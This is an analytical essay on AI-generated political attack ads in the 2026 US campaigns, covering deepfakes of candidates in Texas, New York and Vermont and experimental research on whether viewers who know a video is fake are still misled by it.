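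The song turns a real remark by Talarico about his affection for some children into a wish to change the gender of all children. In a podcast interview in August 2023, he was asked what he loved besides family and friends, and he named the trans children who had come to the State Capitol the day before to argue for their own humanity. On June 8, 2026, two days before the group posted one of its ads, he told another interviewer that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors, the policy the song mocks.

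The dress was harmless because viewers can easily tell that Talarico did not put it on. But the absurd scene doesn't help them tell whether the lyrics exaggerate a position he holds or assign him one he rejects. Satire depends on exaggeration, and people who enjoy it generally assume that there is something there to exaggerate, so it was not obvious that the lyrics were misleading.

Another ad in the series distorts Talarico's words in a way that hardly needs AI. He had said that the southern border should be like a front porch, with "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". The ad leaves out the lock and shows him sweeping the ground in front of a border fence and rolling out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome", while tattooed men with guns cheer. Paxton and other critics had already cut the quotation in the same place, and the ad used AI only to illustrate the shortened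 version. Talarico's spokesperson, JT Ennis, told Tuquero that his opponents were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI" because they could not rely on facts. Citizens for Sanity did not answer Tuquero's questions.

### When the quotation is real and the speaker is not

The hardest ad to classify came from the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races. On March 11, about a week after Talarico won his primary, it published a video in which a lifelike Talarico looks into the camera and reads his old social media posts. Tuquero correctly says that the posts are real and the clips of Talarico reading them are not, but this summary omits a third element of the ad.

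In one of the posts, from 2021, Talarico wrote, "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." According to The Express Tribune (2026), a voice in the ad then whispers "white men" and the artificial Talarico adds, "So true. So true." The real Talarico did not write that comment. Shuham reports that the artificial Talarico also introduces a post with the invented remark "this one is touching". The narrator calls the performance "a dramatic reading", and the words "AI generated" appear faintly in the lower right-hand corner.

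I don't think the invented sentences are harmless, even though they are short and contain no policy. Voters can learn from an old post what Talarico thought five years ago, or at least what he was willing to type. The invented "So true" makes it seem that he still thinks so and is pleased with himself for it. The ad attacks his character, and its makers invented the strongest evidence they used.

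In the committee's favour, a "dramatic reading" of somebody's posts is a familiar comic form, and anyone can look the posts up. If an actor had read them with the same smirking asides, most viewers would have understood that the asides were the actor's. But here the posts and the asides come from the same face and voice, and the mark in the corner applies equally to both. On X, the video circulated with the caption "James Talarico, in his own words". That was accurate for most of the script, so viewers had no reason to question the rest.

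The same committee had made a simpler ad the previous autumn. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* reports that in October 2025 the committee released an attack ad with a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The ad's central quotation was real, but Schumer had given it to a print outlet, so there was no footage of him saying it. The committee fabricated the footage, including his face and tone of voice.

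The Schumer video can mislead viewers even though the quotation is real, because a printed sentence has no expression. Somebody had to decide whether the artificial Schumer should look grave, tired or delighted, and people infer a good deal from that. The Talarico ad goes further by putting the attitude into words, so I would rank the Schumer ad as less deceptive, though not by as much as a count of invented words would suggest.

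Paxton's early September general-election ad against Talarico makes it even harder to tell whose words we are hearing. The ad depicts Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary, is "not Christian", and creates six genders. He starts with a pen and ends with crayons, drawing himself in a crown across an open Bible. Rahmanan describes the ad as an imaginary performance of the opponent's supposed cultural deviance, in which the exaggeration is the entertainment.

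Reporters described the script differently. Dale Leal writes that the ad quotes remarks Talarico did make but places them in an unbelievable context. Shuham says it refers to several out-of-context quotations. Rogelberg calls the monologue "fabricated". Axios gives the most exact account, saying that the ad combined real remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity and altered some of the wording. If Axios is right, the other descriptions are all partly right, because the ad's makers used Talarico's remarks to write new sentences with the phrase "Let there be". Journalists who had time to check still described the words differently, so a viewer who saw the ad once had little chance of telling which words were Talarico's. The notice that appears after twenty seconds mentions only "certain video content".

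Talarico answered that his opponents had no real attacks and were "firing up their data centers and making up fake ones". He also accused them of lying about a candidate. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to use the quotations alone, because the fake made things less clear and exposed him to the public's dislike of AI.

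### "Everybody knows it's AI"

Videos from the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, show the Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, robbing a bank, helping drug dealers and gambling with taxpayers' money. In others, she gardens with Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, while the two supposedly conspire to raise the cost of living. Walter Shub, who makes AI satire for conservative and pro-Israel audiences, produced most of the videos. When Democrats complained, Blakeman gave the bluntest defence of such ads: "Everybody knows it's AI and it's funny—so what's your problem? Get a life!" *AI makes political cheap shots cheap*, which repeats the remark from the *New York Post*, adds that only some of the ads end with an AI label.

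Blakeman's defence works well for the bank robbery, because voters would already have heard if Hochul had robbed a bank. It is weaker for the gardening, since a governor and a mayor might well appear together in a garden, although the conspiracy is still plainly a joke. The missing labels are harder to excuse, even by Blakeman's own reasoning. If everybody already knows the ads aren't real, a label tells viewers nothing new, and there is no obvious reason to label one ad and not the next.

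Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, disputes Blakeman's claim about "everybody". She told The Texas Tribune that lots of people mistake parody for the real thing because they are busy and scrolling quickly, and that the makers of fake ads are too often happy to be taken literally. Fact-checkers hear mainly from people who were confused, so her experience doesn't show how common the confusion is. But Blakeman's claim is about how the audience understands the ad, so a candidate can't settle it by saying he was joking.

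Patrick's campaign also defended its ad as parody, although a parody normally gives the audience some early sign that it is one. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, ran a video that used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, with cloned voices, to portray the incumbent, Angelia Orr, as a friend of America's adversaries. At the very end, the narrator says that the ad "is a parody using AI video tools". Wall's campaign had a better argument than Patrick's. Her spokesperson accepted that AI could deceive people, but said the campaign used it only for points it could prove with documents, and cited the sources so that viewers could look them up.

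This moves the argument from the picture to the accusation it illustrates, which I think is the right focus. Anyone can compare Orr's voting record with the ad's claims about it. But a citation for a vote cannot support the suggestion that Putin would approve of that vote, and the documents do not mention him.

### Flattering uses, and a crowd that may not have existed

The Washington Examiner probably overstates the pattern when it reports that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. The Donut mentions a video that shows Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, as a superhero rescuing civilians. Caldwell (2026), in *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*, describes a largely AI-generated video in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman running for governor of New Jersey, fights Trump in a boxing ring. Caldwell presents the video as new in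 April 2026, but it is probably from 2025, when New Jersey elected its governor. Both videos are soft fakes in Daepp and colleagues' terms, and they seem unlikely to deceive anyone.

Democratic politicians also used AI for attacks, though much less often than Republicans. Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor of New York, drew widespread criticism in 2025 for AI-made ads about Mamdani, who beat him in the race for mayor.

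It is less certain whether Crockett's February 8 ad, "Texans don't back down. We rise.", used AI. The ad presents her as a warrior for Texans' rights and closes with a picture of her surrounded by dozens of supporters. Gemini, Google's chatbot, identified the picture as made with Google's AI. Texas Tribune reporters noticed that some faces and bodies in the crowd were blurred while Crockett and the people next to her were sharp, but said they couldn't be certain because of the video's quality. Her campaign replied that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" and union labour, but did not say whether it had used AI.

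If the crowd is artificial, the ad gives voters false evidence of support for the candidate, who has every reason to want to look popular in a contested primary. Viewers had no joke or label to alert them, so they were more likely to believe in those supporters than in Hochul's bank robbery. Yet the ad would barely register on a scale from cartoon to fabricated speech, because it doesn't insult anyone or invent a quote.

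## What happened in Vermont, where the ads were plainly fake?

Vermont's best-known AI video is obviously fake. It ends with a candidate for Congress lifting the sitting congresswoman in the bucket of a backhoe and dropping her into a dumpster. Most of the AI-generated political material that made news in the state was about as obviously fake, so Vermont is a good place to examine the defence Blakeman gave in New York, that a fake does no harm if everybody knows it is one.

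### The dumpster video

Hank Poitras, a Brattleboro man better known online as "Planet Hank", posted the video on June 7, 2026. According to Robinson (2026), in *Content creator ‘Planet Hank’ sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe*, he had built a large following by filming police arrests. He also hosted livestreams about politics. The video's two characters are Becca Balint, the Democrat who holds Vermont's only seat in the U.S. House, and Mark Coester, a logger who lost to her in 2024 and was seeking the Republican nomination again.

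Seven Days, a Burlington newspaper, described the video two days after it appeared. An artificial Balint stands in front of the Vermont Statehouse and announces, "Straws are banned, and if those farmers don't like it, they can leave." She calls Vermont her state and boasts that nobody can stop her from spending taxpayers' money. An artificial Coester answers that "Vermont is for Americans", not "radical communists". He wags a finger at her on the Statehouse steps, tells her to go back to New Jersey and promises to cut taxes. Then he climbs into the backhoe and scoops up Balint, who is screaming and now wears a French-style beret. A narrator urges viewers to "help Vermont take out the trash".

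No sensible viewer will believe that Coester put Balint in a dumpster, but a voter who doesn't follow her closely might wonder whether she wants to ban straws. Knowing that the backhoe scene is fake wouldn't answer that question. Some of her lines in the speech are too crude to cause much confusion. "I decide what's going to happen" is how people imagine an arrogant politician talking, and few real politicians would say it on camera. The straw ban is more believable because it is an ordinary sort of policy. In the newspaper's description, the speech also comes before the backhoe, so anyone who scrolled on after a few seconds would have missed the most obvious signs of a joke.

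The video carried no AI label and did not name its maker. Neither campaign made it, according to the public radio station WAMC's interview *Vermont Congresswoman Becca Balint discusses issues including an AI video*. Coester said he had not created or paid for the video but had shared it as soon as he saw it. His position was therefore much like Spencer Pratt's in Los Angeles.

By the afternoon of June 9, the copy on X had 841 views. A month later, Poitras put the total at more than 30,000. These figures aren't directly comparable, because he had posted the video on more than one account, but press coverage probably brought in a good part of the later audience. It is unclear how many viewers could vote in Vermont.

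### Offensive, hilarious or vulgar

Balint called the video offensive and "a dangerous example of what happens when AI is used to deceive voters". She objected to somebody faking her voice and image to put words in her mouth. She also pointed to the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill she had introduced to protect people from unauthorised AI replicas of themselves.

The following week, she also told WAMC that Vermonters who see or hear her speaking should know that it is actually her. She said she had never said the things the video shows her saying, and that they would leave somebody with "an impression that is absolutely not true".

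"Deceive" seems the weakest part of Balint's case. She said most constituents were disgusted by the video, and described a woman who stopped her on the street in Brattleboro, angry about it and worried that it was dangerous for democracy. That woman evidently knew it wasn't real. Balint had every reason to mention a constituent who had been fooled, if she had met one. Her complaint about a false impression is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to have been fooled by the pictures.

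Coester told Seven Days that the video was "hilarious", "obviously satire" and "not trying to portray anybody saying something they didn't". Taken literally, the last claim is wrong, because the artificial Balint says several things that the real one denies having said. Coester may have meant that nobody was supposed to believe she had said them, which is a more reasonable defence. Matt Birong, a Democratic state representative whose committee had worked on Vermont's new law on AI in political media, called the video "bonkers" and said it was the type of irresponsible content that the law was meant to address.

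The state Republican chair, Paul Dame, criticised both candidates. WAMC's *Vermont GOP chair chastises Republican House candidate* quotes him as writing that Coester and Balint had "disqualified themselves" from representing Vermont in Washington. He called Coester's comments to the press "coarse and vulgar", and Coester had indeed used crude names for the reporter and the state's Democrats. He accused Balint of having used similar language about immigrants the year before. Dame was objecting to things the two candidates had really said, and he doesn't seem to have been concerned about the invented speech. He was also among those who had criticised Poitras earlier in the year for posts that Vermont Public, the state's public broadcaster, described as misogynistic and racist.

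### The satire defence

Poitras defended the video in a federal lawsuit on July 8, after the state's attorney general, Charity Clark, began investigating whether it broke the new law, Act 75. He argued that only "a very young child or an unusually gullible person" would think the video was real, and cited the beret as evidence. He described the video as satire of Balint's political views, her candidacy and her "elite persona". His lawyer, Brady Toensing, a former vice chair of the state Republican Party, said Vermonters were born with the right to mock their leaders and did not need the government to grant it.

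This argument has considerable merit. Cartoonists have always put words into politicians' mouths, and readers don't expect a transcript. The attorney general's questions mentioned Balint but not Coester, and Poitras jokingly asked in the lawsuit who was to say that the video didn't reflect badly on a man who "violently" scoops up a woman half his size. The point is fair, because viewers can draw more than one conclusion from a satire, including conclusions its maker didn't intend.

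Yet most of the defence is about whether viewers would believe the event took place, while Balint's complaint was about what they would think of her afterwards. On that point, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If the video is a commentary on her views and persona, then Poitras wanted viewers to form a certain opinion of her. Balint thinks that opinion is false, and the beret and the dumpster don't show whether she is right.

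Clark's office had asked Poitras whether he made the video himself, which AI tools and prompts he used, and whether he intended it to look realistic, Seven Days reported in July. The last question is about what he intended, which may differ from what his viewers understood. In the lawsuit, Poitras said that he had used AI to lampoon Vermont politicians and planned to continue, "especially in the election season".

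### "Planet Hank" as a verb

By September 9, a federal judge had blocked the investigation, and Flavin reports that AI-generated political content became more popular on Vermont social media afterwards. The ruling may well have encouraged people, though campaigns usually get busier in September anyway.

That month, Curtis Hier founded Flip Vermont Red, a political action committee that aims to elect more Republicans to the state legislature. Hier told Flavin that the idea came from a remark somebody made to him about Dave Wolk, an independent candidate for the state Senate: "Oh, I wish we could 'Planet Hank' Dave Wolk." Hier decided he could do it himself. He didn't define the verb, but it apparently means using AI to ridicule a politician, as Poitras's video did.

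The committee's first Facebook post was a real photograph of Ruth Hardy, a Democratic state senator from Addison County, overlaid with text criticising her part in overriding the governor's 2024 veto of a land use bill. The post did not use AI. According to the summary the Valley News printed with Flavin's story, Flip Vermont Red also used AI-generated content against Democrats such as Hardy.

The accusation made with the photograph concerns something specific Hardy did in office, and a reader can look up the vote. In the dumpster video, the only evidence that Balint has contempt for farmers is a speech somebody invented for her. The better-founded attack here is the one without AI, but the choice of picture does not determine how well a committee supports its accusation. Hier could have put an invented quotation over the photograph, or an AI-generated Hardy beside her real voting record.

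### Which of these were ads?

People in Vermont used the word "ad" loosely. Balint and her interviewer at WAMC both called Poitras's video an ad, while Coester insisted it wasn't a political ad at all. Coester had a case, at least in the everyday sense of the word, because an individual posted the video on his own accounts and none of the reports mention anyone paying to show it to voters. Flip Vermont Red is a political committee, so its material is closer to campaign advertising, but the items Flavin describes are posts on a Facebook page, which become paid ads only if the committee pays Facebook to show them to more people.

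Flanders (2026) reported in October, in *AI Political Ads Are Proliferating in Vermont, but Are Clearly Fakes*, that candidates too were using AI to produce ads cheaply. The savings probably matter more in a small state than in a Senate race in Texas or Ohio. A super PAC that spends several hundred thousand dollars on airtime saves only a fraction of its budget by making the ad with AI. For a candidate for the Vermont legislature who posts a clip on Facebook for free, production may be the entire cost, and the candidate might not make the clip without AI.

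Free posts, unlike paid ads, add nothing to the Wesleyan Media Project's national spending totals, so Vermonters could have seen a lot of AI-generated political material that barely shows up in those totals. Viewers can guess what a committee called Flip Vermont Red wants from them, but they have less to go on when a video has no name on it, particularly once other people have shared it.

### What "clearly fake" rests on

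Flanders's story appeared in Seven Days on October 21, less than two weeks before the vote. He concluded that nobody had so far used AI to try to convince Vermont voters that an image was real, and the headline called the ads "clearly fakes". A reporter can reasonably judge what the ads' makers intended and how the ads look, but neither judgment shows what voters believed.

Voters may not have seen the ads the way reporters did. A journalist writing about AI ads usually knows beforehand that a clip involves AI, knows the candidates, and watches to the end. A voter may see ten seconds of the same clip on a phone while scrolling through unrelated posts.

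No one seems to have polled Vermonters about the ads. A researcher could easily show people the dumpster video in an ordinary feed, then ask whether the scene really happened and, separately, whether Balint wants to ban straws. Nearly everyone would probably recognize that the scene was fake. The second question would better test Balint's complaint, and we can't predict how people would answer it from the fact that the video is "clearly fake".

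Even so, Flanders is probably right about the pictures. The dumpster video's critics were angry, but none of those whom reporters quoted said they had believed it. His conclusion is also limited to images. A candidate could fully accept it and still object to what an obviously artificial version of her had said.

### Harp's fashion magazines, and some very green hills

Randall Harp, a philosopher at the University of Vermont, bases his comparison with fashion magazines on the "cumulative effect" of pictures that readers know are manipulated. He also told Flavin that the brain sometimes can't process content as satire when it "looks like reality".

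These are separate claims that would need different evidence. If people fail to recognise satire because it looks real, the ads are not clearly fake to everyone, and a survey could count those viewers. The magazine argument depends on viewers recognising the fakes, so a researcher would have to follow people who know the videos are artificial and see whether their opinions shift anyway.

The comparison fits the dumpster video only loosely. A retouched photograph shows a body that somebody might have, so readers can measure themselves against it, but nobody measures a congresswoman against a woman in a backhoe bucket. If anything carries over, it is probably the video's portrayal of Balint as arrogant and contemptuous of farmers, which voters may start to find familiar if they keep seeing it. One video in June could hardly do this, but a steady supply through the autumn might, and Flanders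 described the ads as proliferating.

Satirists could fairly reply that they have always worked this way. A newspaper cartoonist may draw the same governor as a pig for eight years, presumably hoping to influence how readers see the governor. If Harp is right, his argument applies to the cartoonist too. AI mainly increases the number of people who can do this, since someone like Hier can take up the style within weeks without being able to draw.

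Harp's comparison works better for another kind of AI image that circulated in Vermont. The Vermont Political Observer's *The Rich Scent of Astroturf Descends Upon Our Verdant Landscape* (2026), a post on an opinion blog, complained in June about AI-generated pictures of the Vermont countryside and named The Vermont Party, a conservative group, as their main source. The post linked the pictures to a campaign of nostalgia for a simpler, purer state. It objected that Vermont before the freeways was a place of "desperate, grinding poverty", with a weak economy and a state government too small to look after people.

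Like a retouched photograph, such a landscape shows something that could exist, and it encourages viewers to compare their own surroundings with it. It contains no joke to make them wary. Even viewers who know that software made the image may come away with too rosy an idea of how people used to live there. Tourist calendars have long encouraged the same mistake with pictures of real hills.

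## Can an ad that viewers know is fake still mislead them?

When Bruce Blakeman said that everybody knew his videos were AI, he meant that nobody would think Kathy Hochul had robbed a bank. In Vermont, Becca Balint complained that a video could give people a false impression of her, which might happen even if they knew it was fake. Blakeman and Balint were talking about different effects, and "mislead" can cover at least four. A hypothetical ad helps distinguish them.

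Laura Finch, an imaginary state senator, is running for Congress. In an attack ad, a lifelike AI version of her stands outside a small-town hospital in a sequinned jacket and auctions off the building. "Sold!" she cries. "They can drive to the city." The real Finch has never wanted to close the hospital, though she once voted against a bill to fund it because she thought the sum was too small. The ad could affect its viewers in these ways:

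- They believe that a camera recorded Finch holding the auction, or at least saying those words.
- They know that software made the scene, but conclude that Finch wants to close the hospital.
- They know that she has no such plan, but like her less after watching her gloat.
- They see through the ad and then, a week later, dismiss a genuine recording of Finch's opponent insulting nurses, because it is probably AI too.

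Blakeman's defence deals only with people who mistake the auction for real footage. Researchers have often focused on them too. *Beyond Credibility*, an article on manipulated pictures and video, notes that more studies measure whether people find a fake credible than measure false beliefs. It argues that the two should be treated separately, because material can shape what people think even if they don't find it credible.

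### Taking the scene for real footage

In the autumn of 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether fake video fools people more than other kinds of fake (*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, 2025). They invented a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for that year's Democratic presidential nomination, and made a deepfake of it with industry partners and a professional actor. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news stories. Some feeds also included the scandal as a video, an audio clip, a written story or a comic impersonation. Others included an ordinary attack ad, or only the real stories.

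In a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people, the deepfake video of Warren deceived 42 percent of those who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). These rates are high, but the text deceived people as often as the video did, without a realistic face or voice. People seem to have judged the story more by whether Warren would do such a thing than by whether the picture looked right.

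Video tools have improved enormously since 2020, so the 42 percent may well be higher now, but if realism added nothing then, more realism may not add much. Gillian Murphy and her colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with public tools. His fakes could fool voters too, but they may not have been more effective than plain text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*.

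In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked the same people to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. The easiest to identify was the most outlandish, in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election, and 89 percent got it right. Only 21 percent correctly identified the hardest, which showed Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan in a debate. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, concluded that a deepfake becomes less believable as the event in it becomes more controversial, which limits its power to start a scandal.

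Viewers are apparently more likely to believe a fake clip if it shows something ordinary. This helps Hochul and Finch, since few people will believe in a hospital auction. Sherrod Brown may be more at risk, because the deepfake of him did nothing stranger than eat cake.

The closest thing to a test with 2026 technology is a study that Utah Valley University researchers published in June. They showed 632 people one of four videos about a fictional ballot measure, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). Two were real and two were deepfakes, and each pair had one video for the measure and one against. Almost 60 percent of the people who saw a deepfake said it was real, and only half of those who saw a real video recognised it as authentic. The participants who were most sure of their judgement were three times as likely to be wrong.

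Viewers were more or less guessing whether a modern deepfake of an ordinary speech was real. The videos contained no joke or unlikely event to help them, so the study is informative about realistic videos but hardly at all about satire. The real and fake videos did not differ significantly in how far they changed opinions about the ballot measure. An argument for a measure is equally good or bad whoever recites it, so viewers had no particular reason to discount the fake. A fabricated confession would be different, because its value as evidence depends entirely on the person having said it.

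The best evidence on satire concerns written jokes. In 2019, communication researchers Garrett, Bond and Poulsen ran a survey, described in Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*. Every two weeks for six months, they collected ten of the most widely shared false political stories on social media, some of them satire, and asked more than 800 Americans whether claims from them were true. Twenty-three of the false claims came from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site. Eight of those were each rated "definitely true" by at least 15 percent of Republicans. Democrats were more often fooled by The Onion, and almost one in eight was certain of its claim that Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway had questioned the value of the rule of law.

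These figures support fact-checker Angie Holan's warning that people who are busy and scrolling miss the clues that something is a parody. But the survey tested claims, not the articles themselves. A Republican who ticked "definitely true" might have misread a joke, heard the claim from someone who misread the joke, or never seen the claim before and found it plausible. Only the first is quite what Holan describes, though the difference hardly matters to the politician in the joke.

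Holan's point is also hard to test in an experiment, because participants know they will face questions and probably watch more carefully than they would at home. The survey is a better guide to ordinary life in this respect. But it would be a mistake to apply the 15 percent to AI-generated ads, because a Babylon Bee headline looks like any other headline, while an ad showing a sequinned senator with a gavel gives a hurried viewer more signs that it is fake.

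### Knowing it is fake and accepting the accusation

"Continued influence" is psychologists' term for the effect that information still has on a person's judgement after they have been told it is false. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested for it, with 175, 275 and 223 people.

In the first two experiments, in November 2022 and April 2023, American participants read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official. They then watched a minute of video in which Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, while others saw a deepfake in which the researchers had put a different man's face on the actor. A control group saw the real recording with slot machine noise covering the confession.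 Before the video, some participants read a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and some read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

The third experiment, in September 2024, used newer technology and a less serious offence. British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess that someone had seen her eating meat. Generative AI produced the fake version from a three-minute video of the actress telling an unrelated story.

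Afterwards, participants rated the person's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", and explained their answers. The table shows the share who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | 2022, bribe | 2023, bribe | 2024, meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
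| Real video, no warning | not tested | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | not tested | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession drowned out | 12.0% | 10.4% | not tested |

In 2023, the specific warning removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect. The average guilt rating was 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 with one, and −0.29 for the control group. But warned viewers still rated Carter much guiltier than the control group did, by 0.96 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers are spread) in the first experiment and 0.60 in the second.

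Some of those viewers may not have believed the warning. To check this, Clark and Lewandowsky looked at the people who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people still gave the confession in the video as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. In the third, 15 of 30 did.

Some of this startling result has a fairly mundane explanation. John Carter is fictional, so participants who were asked about his guilt had almost nothing to go on except the video. Similarly, someone who has just watched a thriller can say that the banker did it while knowing that the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky call this problem "nested fiction" and accept that they can't rule it out, although they saw no sign of it in participants' written explanations. Participants were also warned only that the video was fake, not that Carter was honest. He could have taken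 a bribe even if someone else had faked the footage of him admitting it.

A few months later, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger warning on a larger sample. In the first experiment, 1,250 British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning said the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was therefore "likely to be false". Warned participants blamed the politician much less than unwarned ones did, but still significantly more than people who had not seen the video.

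The scoring probably exaggerates that last difference. Half of each person's guilt score came from written answers, which were scored 3 for blaming Whittaker, 0 for mentioning the accusation with doubt, and −3 for not mentioning him. A participant who wrote that someone had accused a politician but nobody could confirm it therefore scored three points more on that answer than someone in the control group, who had never heard the accusation, so the score partly measures whether people had watched the video. This affects the comparison between warned and unwarned viewers much less, because both groups had heard the witness.

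Spearing and colleagues also showed half the viewers a witness with an Indian accent, because earlier research had found listeners trust foreign accents less. British participants found this version more credible than the one with a British accent. One explanation the researchers offer is that people notice the flaws in an artificial voice more easily when they know the accent well.

How far this applies to Laura Finch depends on how much else voters know about her. Voters in a Senate race know a candidate's party, have seen other ads and may hear the candidate's reply, all of which should weaken the influence of one fake. A candidate for a state legislature is much closer to John Carter. If a voter has never seen anything of Finch except the auction, that is all the voter has to judge her by, even if the ad is labeled.

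Neither team's experiments used a joke, and this is their main difference from the ads in Vermont or New York. Clark and Lewandowsky question whether we can learn much about serious deepfakes from reactions to satirical ones, and the reverse is equally doubtful. Viewers who see a sequinned jacket know to expect exaggeration, but they can't tell from the jacket what the truth is.

The nearest evidence on that point is an old finding about Stephen Colbert, which Garrett, Bond and Poulsen mention. Colbert played a conservative pundit on his comedy programme for years, and researchers found that conservative viewers regularly took the performance for his sincere opinions. Those viewers presumably knew they were watching comedy, but they still misread his politics, which is the mistake Balint feared.

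Viewers who sense something false in a deepfake can also blame the politician instead of the video. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) asked 601 people to explain in their own words how they had reacted to one of three political deepfakes. Those who distrusted the one with a plausible message mostly attributed their distrust to the politician's insincerity. A viewer who finds Finch's smile a little off might likewise conclude that Finch is insincere.

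### Liking the candidate less anyway

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, who studies knowledge and false belief, told Axios that people who see a public figure "saying something bad or doing something bad" may keep the negative feeling even when they recognise the ad as synthetic. This differs from continued influence, because a viewer could be right about all of Finch's policies and still think she seems smug because of the ad.

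*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) gives O'Connor the most direct support. The paper came out in March 2026, but the experiments date from 2021. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), Michael Hameleers and three colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Some watched a genuine political speech, and others watched a deepfake of a politician saying something wildly out of character. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an anti-immigrant monologue.

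Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the real speeches, but they still liked both politicians less after watching the deepfakes. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician beforehand, since opponents already thought poorly of the politician. Views on the underlying issues, including the riot, did not change. American participants who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice liked her even less, though they did not find it any more believable.

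O'Connor's reading, that viewers can disbelieve a video and still think less of the politicians in it, is the better one, at least for these clips. The averages alone don't establish it, because they would also show both disbelief and dislike if most people dismissed the video and felt nothing while a minority believed it and were appalled. But some participants saw a fact-check after the video, which made them believe it even less without repairing the politicians' reputations. If all the damage had come from believers, reducing belief should have reduced the damage.

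The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week. Petrova reports only its direction, so we can't say how large it was at first. A campaign that shows its ad once in September will gain little from an effect that fades this quickly. One that shows its ad every evening until election day might gain more, as the result for the repeated Pelosi video suggests.

An absurd fake may even do more damage than a plausible one. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, using deepfakes of a prominent Democratic politician. Viewers found a plausible fake much more credible than the implausible ones, but the implausible ones did more harm to the politician's standing. This suggests that making an ad more ridiculous doesn't necessarily make it harmless. However, the implausible fakes were still lifelike videos of a politician making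 a statement, so they were much less absurd than an ad featuring a dumpster or a dress.

Other results are less favourable to O'Connor. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) compared about 200 people's ratings of Joe Biden before and after they watched a mixture of real and deepfake videos of him. The average rose from 3.68 to 3.77, a change slightly in Biden's favour but not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against lingering dislike, because the real clips could have offset some harm from the fake ones and a sample that size would miss a small effect. Still, it suggests that the effect is not large for a politician about whom people already have opinions.

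Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether fake videos do more harm than other formats and whether fact-checks help. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal on 2,085 people. The videos substantially damaged attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing, but text-only fakes did not. Barari and colleagues had earlier found that a Warren deepfake caused only slightly more ill feeling than the same story in audio or text, and the difference was not significant. Dan also found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm, while Hameleers's team found that they did not.

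The kind of accusation may explain some of this. A fact-check can clear a politician of corruption by showing that the alleged act didn't happen. It is harder to see what one could do for a viewer who has just watched Pelosi talk like a rioter, knows she never did, and still feels uneasy about her. If the kind of accusation does matter, fact-checkers could help Finch with viewers who think she wants to close the hospital, but much less with those who only dislike her manner.

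Thomas Massie worried that the makers of the "throuple" ad were counting on it to fool older voters. In an experiment by Barari and colleagues, people aged 65 and over detected the fakes as well as younger people did, but reacted to them more strongly. Massie may therefore have been right to worry about older voters, though for a different reason.

Viewers who merely like Finch less have arguably been misled, because their dislike rests on a scene somebody else wrote rather than on anything she did. This is open to dispute, since they hold no false belief about her. Attack ads and newspaper cartoons have also always tried to make politicians look unpleasant, and we don't usually call that deception.

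### How that compares with an ordinary ad

Scott Babwah Brennen says in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) that political ads usually don't change voters' minds about candidates. Any harm from an AI-generated ad should therefore be judged against the small effect that political ads usually have on those views.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured that baseline in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020). They tested 49 ads, most from the 2016 presidential campaign, in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, one ad moved opinion of the candidate it was about by roughly 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by less than one percentage point.

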